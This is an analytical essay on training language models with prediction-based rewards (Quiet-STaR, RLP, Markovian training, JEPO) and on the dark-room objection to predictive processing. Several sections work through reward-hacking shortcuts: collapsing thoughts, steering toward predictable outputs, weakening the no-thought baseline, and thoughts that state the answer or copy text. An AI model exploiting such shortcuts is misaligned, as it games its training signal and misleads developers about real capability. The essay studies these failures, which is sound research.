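A policy-gradient method that rewarded actions for the likelihood of the next observation would reinforce actions that lead to predictable observations. Viteri's procedure, as described in the thread, updates the model only to predict observations better. The model can influence the observations it predicts, and its loss is lower when its surroundings are predictable, but the procedure does not reinforce the actions that made them predictable.

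Viteri's remark about being moved around less suggests a mechanism that is weaker and much less direct than a reward, and doesn't need reinforcement. Predictable observations tend to produce small updates, and surprising ones large updates. Because the same parameters produce the predictions and the actions, a large update might also change the model's habits of action as a side effect. Suppose the model has a dull habit, which leads to predictable observations, and a lively one, which leads to surprising ones. Each update has a 1% chance of switching it from the dull habit to the lively one, and a 10% chance of switching it back. In the long run, the model will spend about 91% of its time in the dull habit, although no update favoured dullness. These rates are invented, and real updates might hardly affect the actions, or affect them less as the model learned to predict its livelier surroundings.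 Viteri's prediction could be right, but it needs an experiment.

### Two kinds of string

In Byrnes's example, a model is trained on a dataset in which 99.9% of the strings are "AB" followed by ten random characters and the other 0.1% are "A" followed by eleven C's. Given an "A", the model must predict the next letter. Byrnes took Viteri's view to imply that it would predict "C", since the rest of the string would then be easy to predict, but argued that it would predict "B" with 99.9% confidence. Viteri agreed about ordinary next-token training and said the view was meant only for the set-up that keeps actions separate from observations.

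The table shows the surprisal of each string for a model that has learned the dataset perfectly, assuming the random characters come from a 26-letter alphabet.

| | B and ten random letters | Eleven C's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Surprisal of the first letter after "A" | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| Surprisal of the ten letters after that | 32.581 | 0 |
| Total | 32.582 | 6.908 |

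Ordinary training favours B because the model can't avoid being scored on the random letters by predicting C. If it raised its probability for C to 50%, its average surprisal on the first letter would rise from 0.008 to 0.693 nats, and its surprisal on later letters wouldn't fall. The training program would still put the document's B into the context and score the model on the ten random letters. At each position, the model does best by matching the proportions in the data.

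Now suppose that the model writes the rest of the string itself, and its reward is the log-likelihood that the table gives to the whole string. It gets −6.9 for writing C's and −32.6 for writing B and ten random letters, a difference of 25.7 nats. Although 99.9% of the strings begin with "AB", that probability is split among about 141 trillion possible strings, so the string of C's is about 141 billion times as probable as any one of them. A model that samples from its probabilities will still write the C's only once in a thousand attempts, but a reward for the likelihood of individual strings is highest for the string of C's.

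A policy-gradient method could find this string without any planning by the model. Suppose the model writes 16 strings at a time, in the same proportions as the dataset, and the update compares their rewards. In 98.4% of groups, all 16 strings begin with B and have the same reward, so the update changes nothing. About one group in 63 contains a string of C's. If there is only one, it scores 24.1 nats above the group average, and the other 15 strings each score 1.6 below it. Every update that changes the model makes C's more likely. As they become more common, more groups contain them, until the model writes almost nothing else. If the reward used the model's latest probabilities instead of those in the table, the surprisal of the C string would meanwhile fall from 6.9 nats towards zero.

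Byrnes's example shows that next-token prediction on a dataset doesn't teach a model to favour predictable continuations. But if the model is instead rewarded for the likelihood of its own writing, the same dataset gives it a strong incentive to write predictable strings.

### Why Quiet-STaR keeps the document's words

Quiet-STaR scores each thought on several of the tokens after it. To predict the third token, the model needs tokens in the first two places. Quiet-STaR considers letting the model sample those two tokens itself, but uses the document's own tokens instead.

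Zelikman and colleagues' reason is that sampling the intermediate tokens would raise the entropy of the model's predictions and worsen its text, because it would train the model to "partially disregard its preceding tokens". Consider a document that begins "The train left at 9:40". After "The train left", the model might sample "the", which is a good continuation. It would then have to predict "9:40" after "The train left the". To do well, it would have to give some probability to "9:40" where "station" would make more sense. After many such examples, the model would learn to rely less on the words just before the one it was predicting, and to spread its probability over words that didn't fit them.

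The researchers do not mention steering as a reason for rejecting the alternative, which wouldn't have allowed much of it. The model would have chosen some of the words in the context, but the later tokens used to score it would still have come from the document, so it couldn't have replaced "9:40" with an easier word. Steering would have become possible if the program had also scored the model on a continuation it had written itself.

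The number of tokens scored matters much more when the model writes the text itself. In Quiet-STaR, predicting more than one token ahead raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy did not improve further beyond two tokens, although the thoughts seemed more coherent. Looking further ahead did not make the text less predictable, because the text was fixed. In Byrnes's example, if the model writes the string itself, a reward for the first three letters after "A" favours B, with a surprisal of 6.5 nats against 6.9 for C's. A reward for the first four favours C's, because the surprisal for B rises to 9.8. The longer the scored passage, the more the model can reduce later surprisal by choosing an unlikely first step that makes the rest easier to predict.

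### How the loop closes

A developer could make any of several fairly ordinary changes to these methods that would let a thought change the text it is scored on. In each case, the incentive to steer that text also depends on whether the update credits an output with the reward for its later effects.

- The model writes the continuation, and the program rewards it for the likelihood of what it wrote. The model can then choose simple text, as in the example of the C's. If it thinks first, it has another option, which is to draft ten random letters in its thought and copy them out. The letters would be as varied as before, but easy to predict from the thought. A high likelihood after a thought therefore doesn't prove that the text has become duller.

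- Earlier thoughts stay in the context. In RLP and Quiet-STaR, the thought at one position is hidden from the thoughts at other positions. If the thoughts remained visible, an early one could affect every later prediction. This wouldn't close the loop as long as the program scored only the document's words, and the limit on the average gain would still hold for each of them. But if the program scored the whole transcript, including the thoughts, the model could make its later thoughts predictable by repeating a formula from the first.

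- A person replies to the model, and the program scores the model's prediction of the reply. The model's message is then an action, and a message that invites a one-word answer will usually score better than one that invites a story. A dataset of old conversations doesn't create this incentive, even though it contains replies, because the people in it were answering messages that had already been sent.

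- A tool returns a result, and the program scores the model's prediction of it. A command that rolls a simulated die has an entropy of 1.79 nats, while a command that prints the number 4 has none. A service that has gone offline and returns the same error message to every request is the software equivalent of a broken sensor. If the program scores only the words of a document, however, the model gains by using the tool to look up something relevant, and the document stays the same.

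The choice of what to score also matters when models exchange messages. Viteri described a version of the loop in which the observations were messages from other language models that were learning from internet text at the same time. He expected this to favour honest and efficient communication, because the other models would stop sending messages to a model that communicated badly, and that model would lose information that could lower its loss. His expectation is reasonable if the model is scored on predicting a fixed text that the others have information about. But if it is scored on predicting the messages themselves, it earns the most reward from a partner that always sends the same message.

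## What shortcuts have models found when the text is fixed?

A model can earn a reward for predicting fixed text better without reasoning about the text, although developers hope it will reason. In training, models have also earned the reward by writing almost nothing, by stating the answer, and by copying what they had just read.

### Thoughts that disappear

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a paper from Meta, reports that thoughts got shorter in every experiment with the log-likelihood reward. The experiments used two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with three billion parameters, and four datasets. Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain maths problems with short answers. The other two have mostly long answers. One is a set of about 50,000 proofs, and the other is Alpaca, which contains instructions with model responses.

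The table gives the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a model with a perplexity of 3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The last column is for models given ordinary supervised training to produce the reference answers without thinking.

| | Thought length before | Thought length after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity, trained without thoughts |
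|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 67.29 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 8.92 | 1.55 | 1.99 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 437 | 137.25 | 2.30 | 2.74 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 533 | 13.12 | 1.80 | 2.14 |

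About five tokens in each length are formatting, so Llama's nine-token thoughts about proofs had about four tokens of content, and Qwen's had almost none. The proofs became more predictable, but only as much as they did for a model that never thought. The team also averaged each proof's probability over 32 thoughts. If some thoughts had helped more than others, the logarithm of this average would have been higher than the log-likelihood after a single thought. For Llama, both were −1.1124 nats per token, so it no longer mattered which thought the model wrote.

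On short answers, thoughts shrank early in training and then grew back. These models ended with lower perplexity than those trained without thoughts, so the thoughts were useful.

Thoughts shrank early in training because the models initially predicted a reference answer better directly after the question than after a thought of their own. Quiet-STaR's mixing head dealt with the same problem by giving early thoughts little weight. Without such a device, a model can limit the harm by writing less. To check this, the team had the untrained Llama write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 questions. Among thoughts about the same proof, longer ones tended to give the proof a lower log-likelihood. The correlation was slightly positive when the team pooled thoughts about different proofs, but the correlation within each proof is more relevant because training compares thoughts about the same question.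 On MATH, longer thoughts about the same question also tended to give the answer a lower log-likelihood, but a slightly higher probability. This fits the team's finding that thoughts on short answers did not shrink early in training when the reward was the answer's probability.

The team say they have no complete explanation for why thoughts about proofs never grew back. Long thoughts may take longer to train, because a single reward doesn't show which of several hundred tokens helped. But in that case, forcing the model to keep writing should have helped, and it did not. Another possibility is that a long answer gives the model more room to reason internally. A 200-token proof involves 200 passes through the network, while a short numerical answer involves only a few. Teacher forcing probably adds to this effect. When the model predicts the tenth line of a proof, it already has the nine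 correct lines before it, which are likely to be a better guide than its own sketch, which might take another route. The team suggest testing the idea on answers of intermediate length.

They tried three remedies:

- They penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Thoughts stayed longer, but the reference answers became less probable than without the penalty.
- They subtracted reward for every token by which a thought fell short of a minimum, which they set between 100 and 500 tokens. They chose the size of the penalty to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its thoughts. The result was the same.
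- They first trained the model to predict answers after thoughts it had already written, without changing how it wrote them, so that it would get used to having a thought in the way. Thoughts then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised training with the same amount of computation.

Tang, Wang, Madaan and Munos got a different result in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Their method, JEPO, did better than supervised training on data whose answers a program can't check, and they found thoughts useful for long proofs. JEPO rewards a group of thoughts for the logarithm of the average probability they give the answer, and credits each thought with the difference it makes to that figure. For the four thoughts about the train, the ordinary comparison gives the best thought +0.90 and the worst −1.00, while JEPO gives them +0.36 and −0.21. The smaller penalty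 for a thought that goes wrong might help a model keep writing long thoughts while it is still bad at them.

But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because thoughts also collapsed when the Meta team used JEPO. They fell to 34 tokens for Llama on proofs and to 17 or fewer in the other three cases. The team point instead to the length of training. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Nobody yet knows how much each of these differences contributed.

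If a model's thoughts make its predictions worse, it can predict better by writing less, which is why writing less helped at first. But on short answers, thoughts that initially made predictions worse became useful once the model had learned to write them. On proofs, training may have removed the thoughts before they could improve, since each update favours whatever works best at the time.

RLP does not seem to have had this problem. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical, relevant and focused on what would come next. That sample would reveal a general collapse, but it could easily miss a rarer shortcut. If 2% of thoughts were degenerate, a sample this size would include none of them 36% of the time.

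### Weakening the baseline

The Meta team could tell that thoughts about proofs had stopped helping because they had also trained a model without thoughts. A likelihood-gain reward makes a similar comparison during training, so a model could take another, hypothetical shortcut and make its thoughts appear more helpful by getting worse at predicting without them.

If a model gives "11:05" a probability of 0.9 after a thought and 0.5 without one, the gain in log-likelihood is 0.59 nats. If the probability without a thought then falls to 0.1, the gain rises to 2.20 nats, although the prediction after the thought is no better. The gain can grow without limit this way because the log-likelihood without a thought has no lower bound, whereas the log-likelihood after a thought can't rise above zero.

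In RLP, getting worse at predicting without a thought would raise a model's reported reward, because the baseline is a slowly updated copy of the model. It wouldn't change which thoughts the training reinforces, since the no-thought score cancels when thoughts are compared. The shortcut would affect training if the program adjusted the model's parameters to increase the difference between the scores with and without a thought directly, through both predictions. Each update would then lower the probability the model assigns to the right token without thinking. Hatamizadeh and colleagues avoid this by treating the reward as a fixed number. A developer could still accidentally reintroduce the shortcut by training several versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest average reward.

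Another reassurance comes from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who argue that the baseline can get worse only if the model does first, and that the reward penalises this because it includes the model's own log-likelihood. That holds for a model that gets worse at prediction in general, but a network could get worse at predicting immediately while still predicting well after a thought, because its input differs in the two cases. RLP has no separate training on immediate predictions to prevent this. The cancellation is therefore more reassuring. A model might still drift this way, but the updates wouldn't favour thoughts for causing the drift.

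A frozen baseline, such as the untrained copy in Markovian training, cannot be weakened. But the gain then includes everything the model has learned since training began. If the model learned to give "11:05" a probability of 0.9 without any thought, and the frozen copy still gave it 0.1, the reported gain would be 2.20 nats even if the thought contributed nothing.

A lagging baseline reduces this error, but it gradually takes on any weakness the model develops. At RLP's usual setting, the original parameters' share of the baseline takes 693 training steps to fall by half. Many of the RLP experiments ran for only 200 steps, after which the original parameters still made up 82% of the baseline, so it was nearly frozen. To find out whether thoughts help, a developer can test the current model with and without them and report both scores, because the difference alone doesn't show which score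 has changed.

### Thoughts that state the answer

Viteri and colleagues used Markovian training, in which the model predicts from its thought alone, to teach Llama 3.1 8B to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. In one example near the end of training, the model adds the numbers one at a time in its thought, from "1 + 47 = 48" to "683 + 78 = 761", and then writes "The answer is 761", so predicting the answer only requires copying it.

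The model had only the question when it wrote the thought, so it was not leaking an answer it had been given. Every running total in the example is correct. The predictor can see only the thought, so the thought should end by stating the answer. Before training, the model responded to the same question with general advice about adding numbers in groups and ran out of space before adding any. In another case, it listed the numbers and gave their sum as 2,314, although fifteen numbers below 100 can't add up to more than 1,485. Training raised accuracy on these problems from 1% to 98%.

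It is less clear how much the predictor uses the working. When the researchers replaced 20% of the characters in the thoughts, the predictor lost about half of its correct answers. They attribute this to every digit in the chain being important. But a predictor that ignored the working and copied the final total would do about as badly, because if each digit has an 80% chance of surviving, a three-digit total survives intact 51% of the time. The model could still have needed the working to write the total, but the experiment can't test this because it damages thoughts only after the model has finished them.

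Viteri and colleagues accept that a model could in principle compute an answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They consider this unlikely because they limit the length of thoughts and penalise unusual ones. The low initial accuracy on long sums supports their view, but a model might well compute the answer to an easier question before it starts to write. They do not claim that the thoughts fully reflect the model's internal reasoning.

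In other set-ups, stating the answer is a fault. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites a question to help a second model solve it. The rewriter is rewarded if the second model answers correctly, but penalized if its new wording makes the correct answer much more predictable to a third model, which acts as a judge. The designers want the rewriter to clarify the question and leave the reasoning to the second model, so it shouldn't add "The answer is 761." Markovian training rewards that same sentence because the reasoning is supposed to happen in the thought.

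A reward can also favour stating an answer over working it out if the training program shows the model the reference answer. Piao and Park show the model this answer to divide the credit for a thought among its tokens. They warn that their method may give credit to "answer-revealing cues", but they do not report a case of it. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly guesses "761" at the start of a thought. The guess might have a probability of 0.01 without the reference answer and 0.9 with it, a difference of 4.5 nats in log-probability. A correct intermediate step, such as "141 + 92 = 233", might have a probability of 0.99 either way, a difference of zero, so the guess would get more credit than the arithmetic.

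### Thoughts that copy the passage

Viteri and colleagues also trained models to continue Wikipedia articles in this way. One passage, about apoptosis, a form of cell death, breaks off in the middle of the word "and", so the text the model must predict begins "d death". The trained model's thought repeats the opening of the article almost word for word and stops at the same place, with "Biochemical events lead to cell changes an". It then adds a fragment of a heading for the prediction. The untrained model's thought for the same passage is about the article's formal style and technical vocabulary, which would help very little with the prediction.

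The thought restores the words that the predictor needs to carry on. It could not have contained the whole continuation, which was twice as long and which the model had not seen. The damage tests on Wikipedia fit this explanation. Removing the last fifth of a thought hurt the Markovian model's predictions by 0.25 nats more than it hurt those of a model that could still see the article, while removing the first fifth hurt both models about equally. The end of the thought, where the continuation has to join on, therefore seems to be the most useful part, although the most recent words usually matter most to a language model anyway.

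Whether copying is a fault depends on what the thought is for. The researchers asked the model to compress its understanding of the passage, and a shortened copy is a reasonable way to do that, but it isn't reasoning. Average log-likelihood on Wikipedia rose from −3.20 to −2.56 nats during training, and an unknown part of that improvement came from passing the article's words to the predictor. In RLP or Quiet-STaR, where the predictor's context includes the article, the same thought would hardly improve prediction.

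The split of average surprisal into entropy and error needs another term when the predictor sees only the thought:

average surprisal = entropy given the passage + information the thought leaves out + predictor's error

In a hypothetical archive, half of the weather reports come from a desert, where the next day is always dry, and half from a coast, where the next day is dry half the time. Given the report, the next day's weather has an average entropy of 0.347 nats. If the predictor is given only a thought that omits the place, its best forecast is a 75% chance of a dry day, and its average surprisal is at least 0.562 nats. Omitting the place therefore adds at least 0.216 nats, and a thought can avoid this increase by copying the place's name from the report.

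Copying reduces the second term. Working out a sum and stating the total reduces the third, and so does leaving out a thought that would only have confused the predictor. Weakening the baseline would reduce none of them. The first term stays the same whatever the model writes, because it depends on the passage and on what other people wrote next. All these thoughts resemble the dark room in that the model lowers surprisal by arranging what the predictor takes in. But a creature in a dark room has also changed what there is to predict, whereas the model can only write more helpful thoughts or discard misleading ones while the text stays fixed.

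## What is the dark-room problem, and how well do the replies work?

Predictive processing holds that animals act to reduce prediction error. The dark-room problem is that an animal could do this by staying in a dark room, where little would surprise it, yet animals don't generally live that way. A model that predicts fixed text doesn't have this option, because it can't change the text. Defenders of the theory have offered several replies, each of which depends on some further feature of the animal or its surroundings. A reply can reassure us about rewarding a system for prediction only if that feature is also present in the system or its surroundings.

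### The objection

The argument has two premises:

1. A creature acts only to minimise its surprisal.
2. Surprisal is lowest where nothing happens.

It follows that a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Since animals explore, play and go out to find food, at least one premise must be false. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) sets out the objection in much this way. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the underlying idea, which is older than the objection, to a 1992 remark by Mumford, who described perfect prediction as the state the cortex strives for and saw no problem in it.

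Hunger alone doesn't explain why minimising surprisal would make the creature leave the dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. As Klein puts it in a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the creature forecasts its hunger accurately, it has no error to remove, so the defender has to give a further reason why it would leave.

### Surprise depends on what a creature expects

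In the 2012 dialogue by Thornton, Friston and Clark, Friston rejects the second premise. His version of the theory, the free-energy principle, holds that all living things act to keep their surprisal low. (A creature can work out its free energy from its own beliefs. Free energy is never less than surprisal, so keeping it low keeps surprisal low too.) Friston agrees that a dark room has low entropy. But entropy depends only on the sensations, while a creature's surprisal also depends on the model it uses to predict them.

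Suppose a creature expects light 90% of the time and darkness 10% of the time. In a meadow with those proportions, its average surprisal is 0.325 nats per moment. A dark room has no entropy, but each moment there has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, so the creature's average surprisal is lower in the meadow.

This works only while the creature goes on expecting light. Suppose it learns by counting and has experienced nine light moments and one dark one. After 23 more dark moments, it gives darkness a probability of 73%, and the room surprises it less than the meadow used to. If it had started with a thousand times as many of each, the same change would take about 22,400 dark moments. Friston compares the dark room to an unexpectedly empty football ground, and says the visitor is surprised only until he finds an explanation, such as having come a day early. A creature in a dark room could find an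 explanation too. Friston's reply therefore keeps the creature out for good only if learning can't revise its expectation of light.

Friston thinks evolution supplies such expectations. Cave animals expect caves and stay in them, while other species expect richer surroundings. He accepts that this is a tautology, since it amounts to saying that dark-room creatures exist only where they can exist, and he compares it to explaining survival by fitness. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2013) goes further and calls the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

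Thornton is not satisfied, and argues that if a creature's probabilities are just the frequencies of its raw sensations, minimising surprise should lead it to block its senses or head for the nearest dark room. If a defender may credit the creature with any model at all, the problem disappears, but the principle that creatures minimise surprise becomes true by definition. Thornton imagines several camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise and all see a patch of pink. One expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. Another expects texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, realises that the pink patch is an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

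Clark answers that natural selection would eliminate robots with unsuitable models. Friston adds that for each environment, one model has the lowest free energy. But Clark points out that many species share a woodland, each adapted to it in its own way. Selection may well explain why a creature has the expectations it has. But knowing that one of Thornton's robots minimises surprise helps us very little in predicting which way it will go unless we also know what it expects.

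### Three problems in one

Sims argues that the dark room stands for three separate difficulties:

- **The niche.** If creatures don't seek the dark room, which surroundings do they seek, and why those?
- **Exploration.** Why do animals play, investigate new things and seize unexpected opportunities?
- **Empirical content.** Does the theory rule anything out?

A built-in expectation of food and warmth deals with the first difficulty but not the second. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would surprise her. A defender can reply that she also has a deeper expectation of being well fed, which outweighs her expectation of poverty. Sims notes that the deeper such expectations are, the more they look like desires. Another explanation of exploration, from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, is that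 a creature will try several options when it can't tell which is best. That explains why an undecided creature varies its behaviour, but not why an animal leaves a comfortable place to look at something new.

Sims also asks how a built-in expectation could survive contrary evidence. Cave animals and their neighbours live in the same world, so experience alone can't explain why only some of them expect darkness, and the expectation must be partly innate. But if the brain stores it as an ordinary belief, prediction errors should gradually erase it. The expectation may instead be built into the body. Cyanobacteria, for example, have a chemical clock that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours without any outside cue, which works like an expectation that a long darkness doesn't erase. If they photosynthesise during the clock's night phase, phosphate builds up and resets the clock.

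This gives Friston's reply the stubborn expectations it needs, but only by treating chemistry and evolution as forms of prediction. The third difficulty is that the more processes the theory counts as prediction, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against it. A defender could instead drop the first premise and allow that animals also seek rewards. Sims thinks few will want to, because the theory's main attraction is that it explains perception and action with a single principle.

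### Are expectations desires under another name?

In 2020, the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* carried an exchange on this question. Sun and Firestone began with how predictions are supposed to cause actions. In Clark's account, a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking a glass of water. Her prediction is false, and she removes the error by drinking. But she could also remove it with less trouble by predicting that she won't drink. Drinking would be her only option if she couldn't revise the prediction, but people do revise it when the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. A defender could build these exceptions into the prediction, but some of them, such as the rules of a religious fast, have to be learned. With enough exceptions, the prediction would describe what she does without explaining it.

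Sun and Firestone compare this to an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement: people repeat actions that have had rewarding consequences. When critics mentioned people who talk to themselves or play music alone, he answered that these people reward themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this answer was empty because it could explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction has the same flaw. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, and give to charity because they predict that they will give, then "predict" has merely replaced "want", and the explanation tells us nothing new.

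Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that creatures make optimistic predictions. An animal in a famine still expects enough glucose in its blood, so it keeps looking for food. How firmly it holds to a prediction depends on the prediction's precision, or the confidence the brain gives it, which can change. For a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, and finds out that she isn't, stops treating that view of herself as a goal and updates it as a belief. On this view, an expectation has to resist contrary evidence only while the creature is acting to make it true.

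Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebos. Confidence that a treatment will relieve pain can reduce responses even in the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate that confidence. This shows that an expectation can help bring about what it predicts, but not that the urge to eat is itself an expectation. They also point out that ordinary explanations can be circular, such as saying that people do charitable things because they want to be charitable. They say the theory makes testable predictions because, once we specify an animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations, all its later behaviour must follow from minimising long-term error. That is a fair answer if researchers can establish the expectations and their precision independently of the behaviour. If they infer that an expectation was precise from the fact that the animal acted on it, Sun and Firestone's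 charge still applies.

*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, a rejoinder by Sun and Firestone, describes a dark room with a thermostat, a nutrient drip, and whatever else the body needs. All of a person's bodily expectations would come true there, but she seems unlikely to stay. She might also expect to see friends and go hiking. But those expectations are optimistic only because she wants such things, and a hermit's optimistic expectations would be different.

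They also raise a problem about pessimism. Someone who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may ask his friends to watch him. If predictions fulfilled themselves, his would drive him to drink, and his friends, who now expect it too, would encourage him. A defender could answer that only precise predictions about bodily movement produce action, and that a gloomy forecast about the evening needn't include any. But the defender must then explain why the man's prediction of staying sober is precise and his prediction of drinking isn't, even though he thinks drinking is more likely. The obvious explanation is that he wants to stay sober.

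### Does it pay to explore?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave a different reply in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that a creature that minimises its error over a long period should accept some surprises now because what it learns will help it avoid surprises later. It should therefore leave the dark room out of curiosity.

The reply is right about some environments, but learning something doesn't by itself lower a creature's total surprisal. Suppose a creature in a silent, dark room can look at a sign that is equally likely to point left or right. Looking adds 0.693 nats of surprisal, because the creature can't predict the sign. If the sign's direction helps it predict something it will experience tomorrow anyway, tomorrow's surprisal falls by at most 0.693 nats on average. In general, if a creature's probabilities are right, its average total surprisal from two observations is at least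 as high as its average surprisal from either one alone.

Information can lower a creature's average surprisal when it helps the creature avoid something unpredictable. Suppose the room will flood tonight, and the creature will have to move into one of two tunnels. One is silent. In the other, it will hear ten sounds, each high or low at random, with a total entropy of 6.931 nats. A sign points to the silent tunnel. A creature that chooses blindly has an average surprisal of 4.159 nats, of which 0.693 comes from finding out which tunnel it is in and the rest from the even chance of hearing the sounds. A creature that looks at the sign first has an average surprisal of 0.693 nats, all from reading the sign.

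So looking at the sign is worthwhile only if the room will flood tonight and the creature plans that far ahead. Otherwise, it does better to ignore the sign. This reply therefore works only if the creature has a long planning horizon and an unstable environment. Even then, the creature explores only to find another dark, quiet room to stay in.

Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues never say how long the period is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, so the reply could fit almost any behaviour. They also mention people who reread a favourite poem, though it teaches them little, and people with a terminal illness who take an exciting last trip, though they will have no time to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing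 testable models, not as a hypothesis to test directly.

### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues do not rely only on the long horizon. In their models, a creature chooses actions by their expected free energy, and this quantity explicitly rewards gaining information:

expected free energy = average surprisal of the outcomes relative to the creature's preferences − information it expects to gain

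The preferences, often called prior preferences, are probabilities for the possible outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the creature wants more. The information gained is the average change in the creature's beliefs about the hidden state of the world, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before the observation. The creature prefers actions with low expected free energy.

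Suppose there is food outside the room, and the creature thinks the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the creature stays inside, it sees only darkness. If it looks out, it sees which side the food is on. It has no favourite among the three possible sights (darkness, food on the left and food on the right), so its preferences give each a probability of one third.

| | Stay in the dark | Look outside |
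|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal relative to preferences | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 1.099 | 0.405 |

Looking outside scores better, and the difference comes entirely from the information. But if the creature's preferences gave darkness a probability of 80% and each sight of food 10%, it would stay, because staying would score 0.223 and looking 1.609, and lower is better. In this example, it looks only if its preferences give darkness a probability below 50%. Once it has seen the food, it learns nothing by looking again unless the food might have moved. Expected free energy therefore makes a creature leave the dark room only if its preference for darkness isn't too strong, and sustains curiosity only while there is something left to learn.

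A creature can also look curious without any reward for information. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with three levers. Either the left or the right lever pays and the other one costs money, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing one. The middle lever pays nothing but shows which of the other two pays. A player that compares only fixed sequences of moves finds that they all pay the same on average, so if it minimizes expected free energy, it pulls the middle lever only because doing so is informative. A player that considers what it will do after seeing the answer would pull the middle lever for the money alone. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, guessing pays 0 on average, while looking first pays 1.

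### Where does the curiosity come from?

Seth and colleagues say that terms promoting exploration "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" and don't have to be added separately. If they did have to be added, the creature would be leaving the dark room for some reason other than minimising surprise. Three of the four researchers had already written a paper that makes the claim harder to defend.

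In that paper, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, ask what it would mean to extend ordinary free energy into the future. Ordinary free energy is an upper limit on surprisal, so lowering it holds surprisal down. They argue that its extension should also be an upper limit on the surprisal of future outcomes, and they construct a quantity with this property, which they call the free energy of the future. They then show that:

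expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

So the information term is included "by construction", in their words, and doesn't follow from minimising surprise. Subtracting it moves the result further from the surprisal that the theory says creatures minimise.

Millidge and colleagues also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because information gain adds to it. The food example shows that this addition can be offset. When the creature looks outside, information gain adds 0.693 nats, but the rest of the free energy of the future falls by the same amount, because what the creature sees then fits the actual position of the food. The total is 1.099 nats whether it looks or stays, so without the extra information term, the creature has no reason to prefer either.

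Millidge and colleagues do find another route to curiosity. They suppose that a creature tries to match the future it predicts to the future it prefers, and they measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This objective contains the same information term, and the example helps to show why. A creature that prefers all three sights equally does badly by staying inside, where it will certainly see darkness. If it looks out, it might see either of two sights, which is closer to the even spread it prefers. The divergence is 1.099 nats for staying and 0.405 for looking, the same figures as in the table. Curiosity can therefore follow from the simple principle of matching predictions to preferences, but a creature that only minimised its surprisal relative to its preferences would not be curious. Millidge and colleagues leave open which quantity the free-energy principle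 requires, and note that their conclusions might change for models in continuous time.

### Putting preferences back

The answer now depends on the preferences, and more recent philosophical work asks what they are. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), argue that predictive processing has split into two theories. In one, creatures act because they make stubbornly optimistic predictions. In the other, they choose actions by expected free energy, and the model stores their preferences separately from their beliefs about the world. The title refers to David Hume, whose followers hold that action requires both a belief and a desire.

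Junker and colleagues illustrate the second theory with a creature that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it correctly learns to expect blue, but it still prefers red. Its beliefs follow the evidence, while its preferences guide its choices as desires do. This avoids the problem of unrevisable predictions, because a creature that learns its water is contaminated can stop wanting the water without changing its other beliefs. But prediction no longer explains everything. They conclude that defenders must choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and a theory that covers all of action. Sun and Firestone would probably agree, although they present the need for desires as an embarrassment, while Junker and colleagues accept it.

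Not everyone accepts that choice. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, see promise in the idea that desires are predictions the brain prioritizes. Like the appeal to precision, this idea needs an independent account of which predictions get priority, or it will face the relabelling objection too.

The dark-room problem returns if a creature's preferences merely copy its predictions. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that can prefer whatever its world model predicts most confidently, and notes that a tendency to choose such outcomes leads directly to the problem. To avoid it, the preferences must come from something other than the creature's success at prediction.

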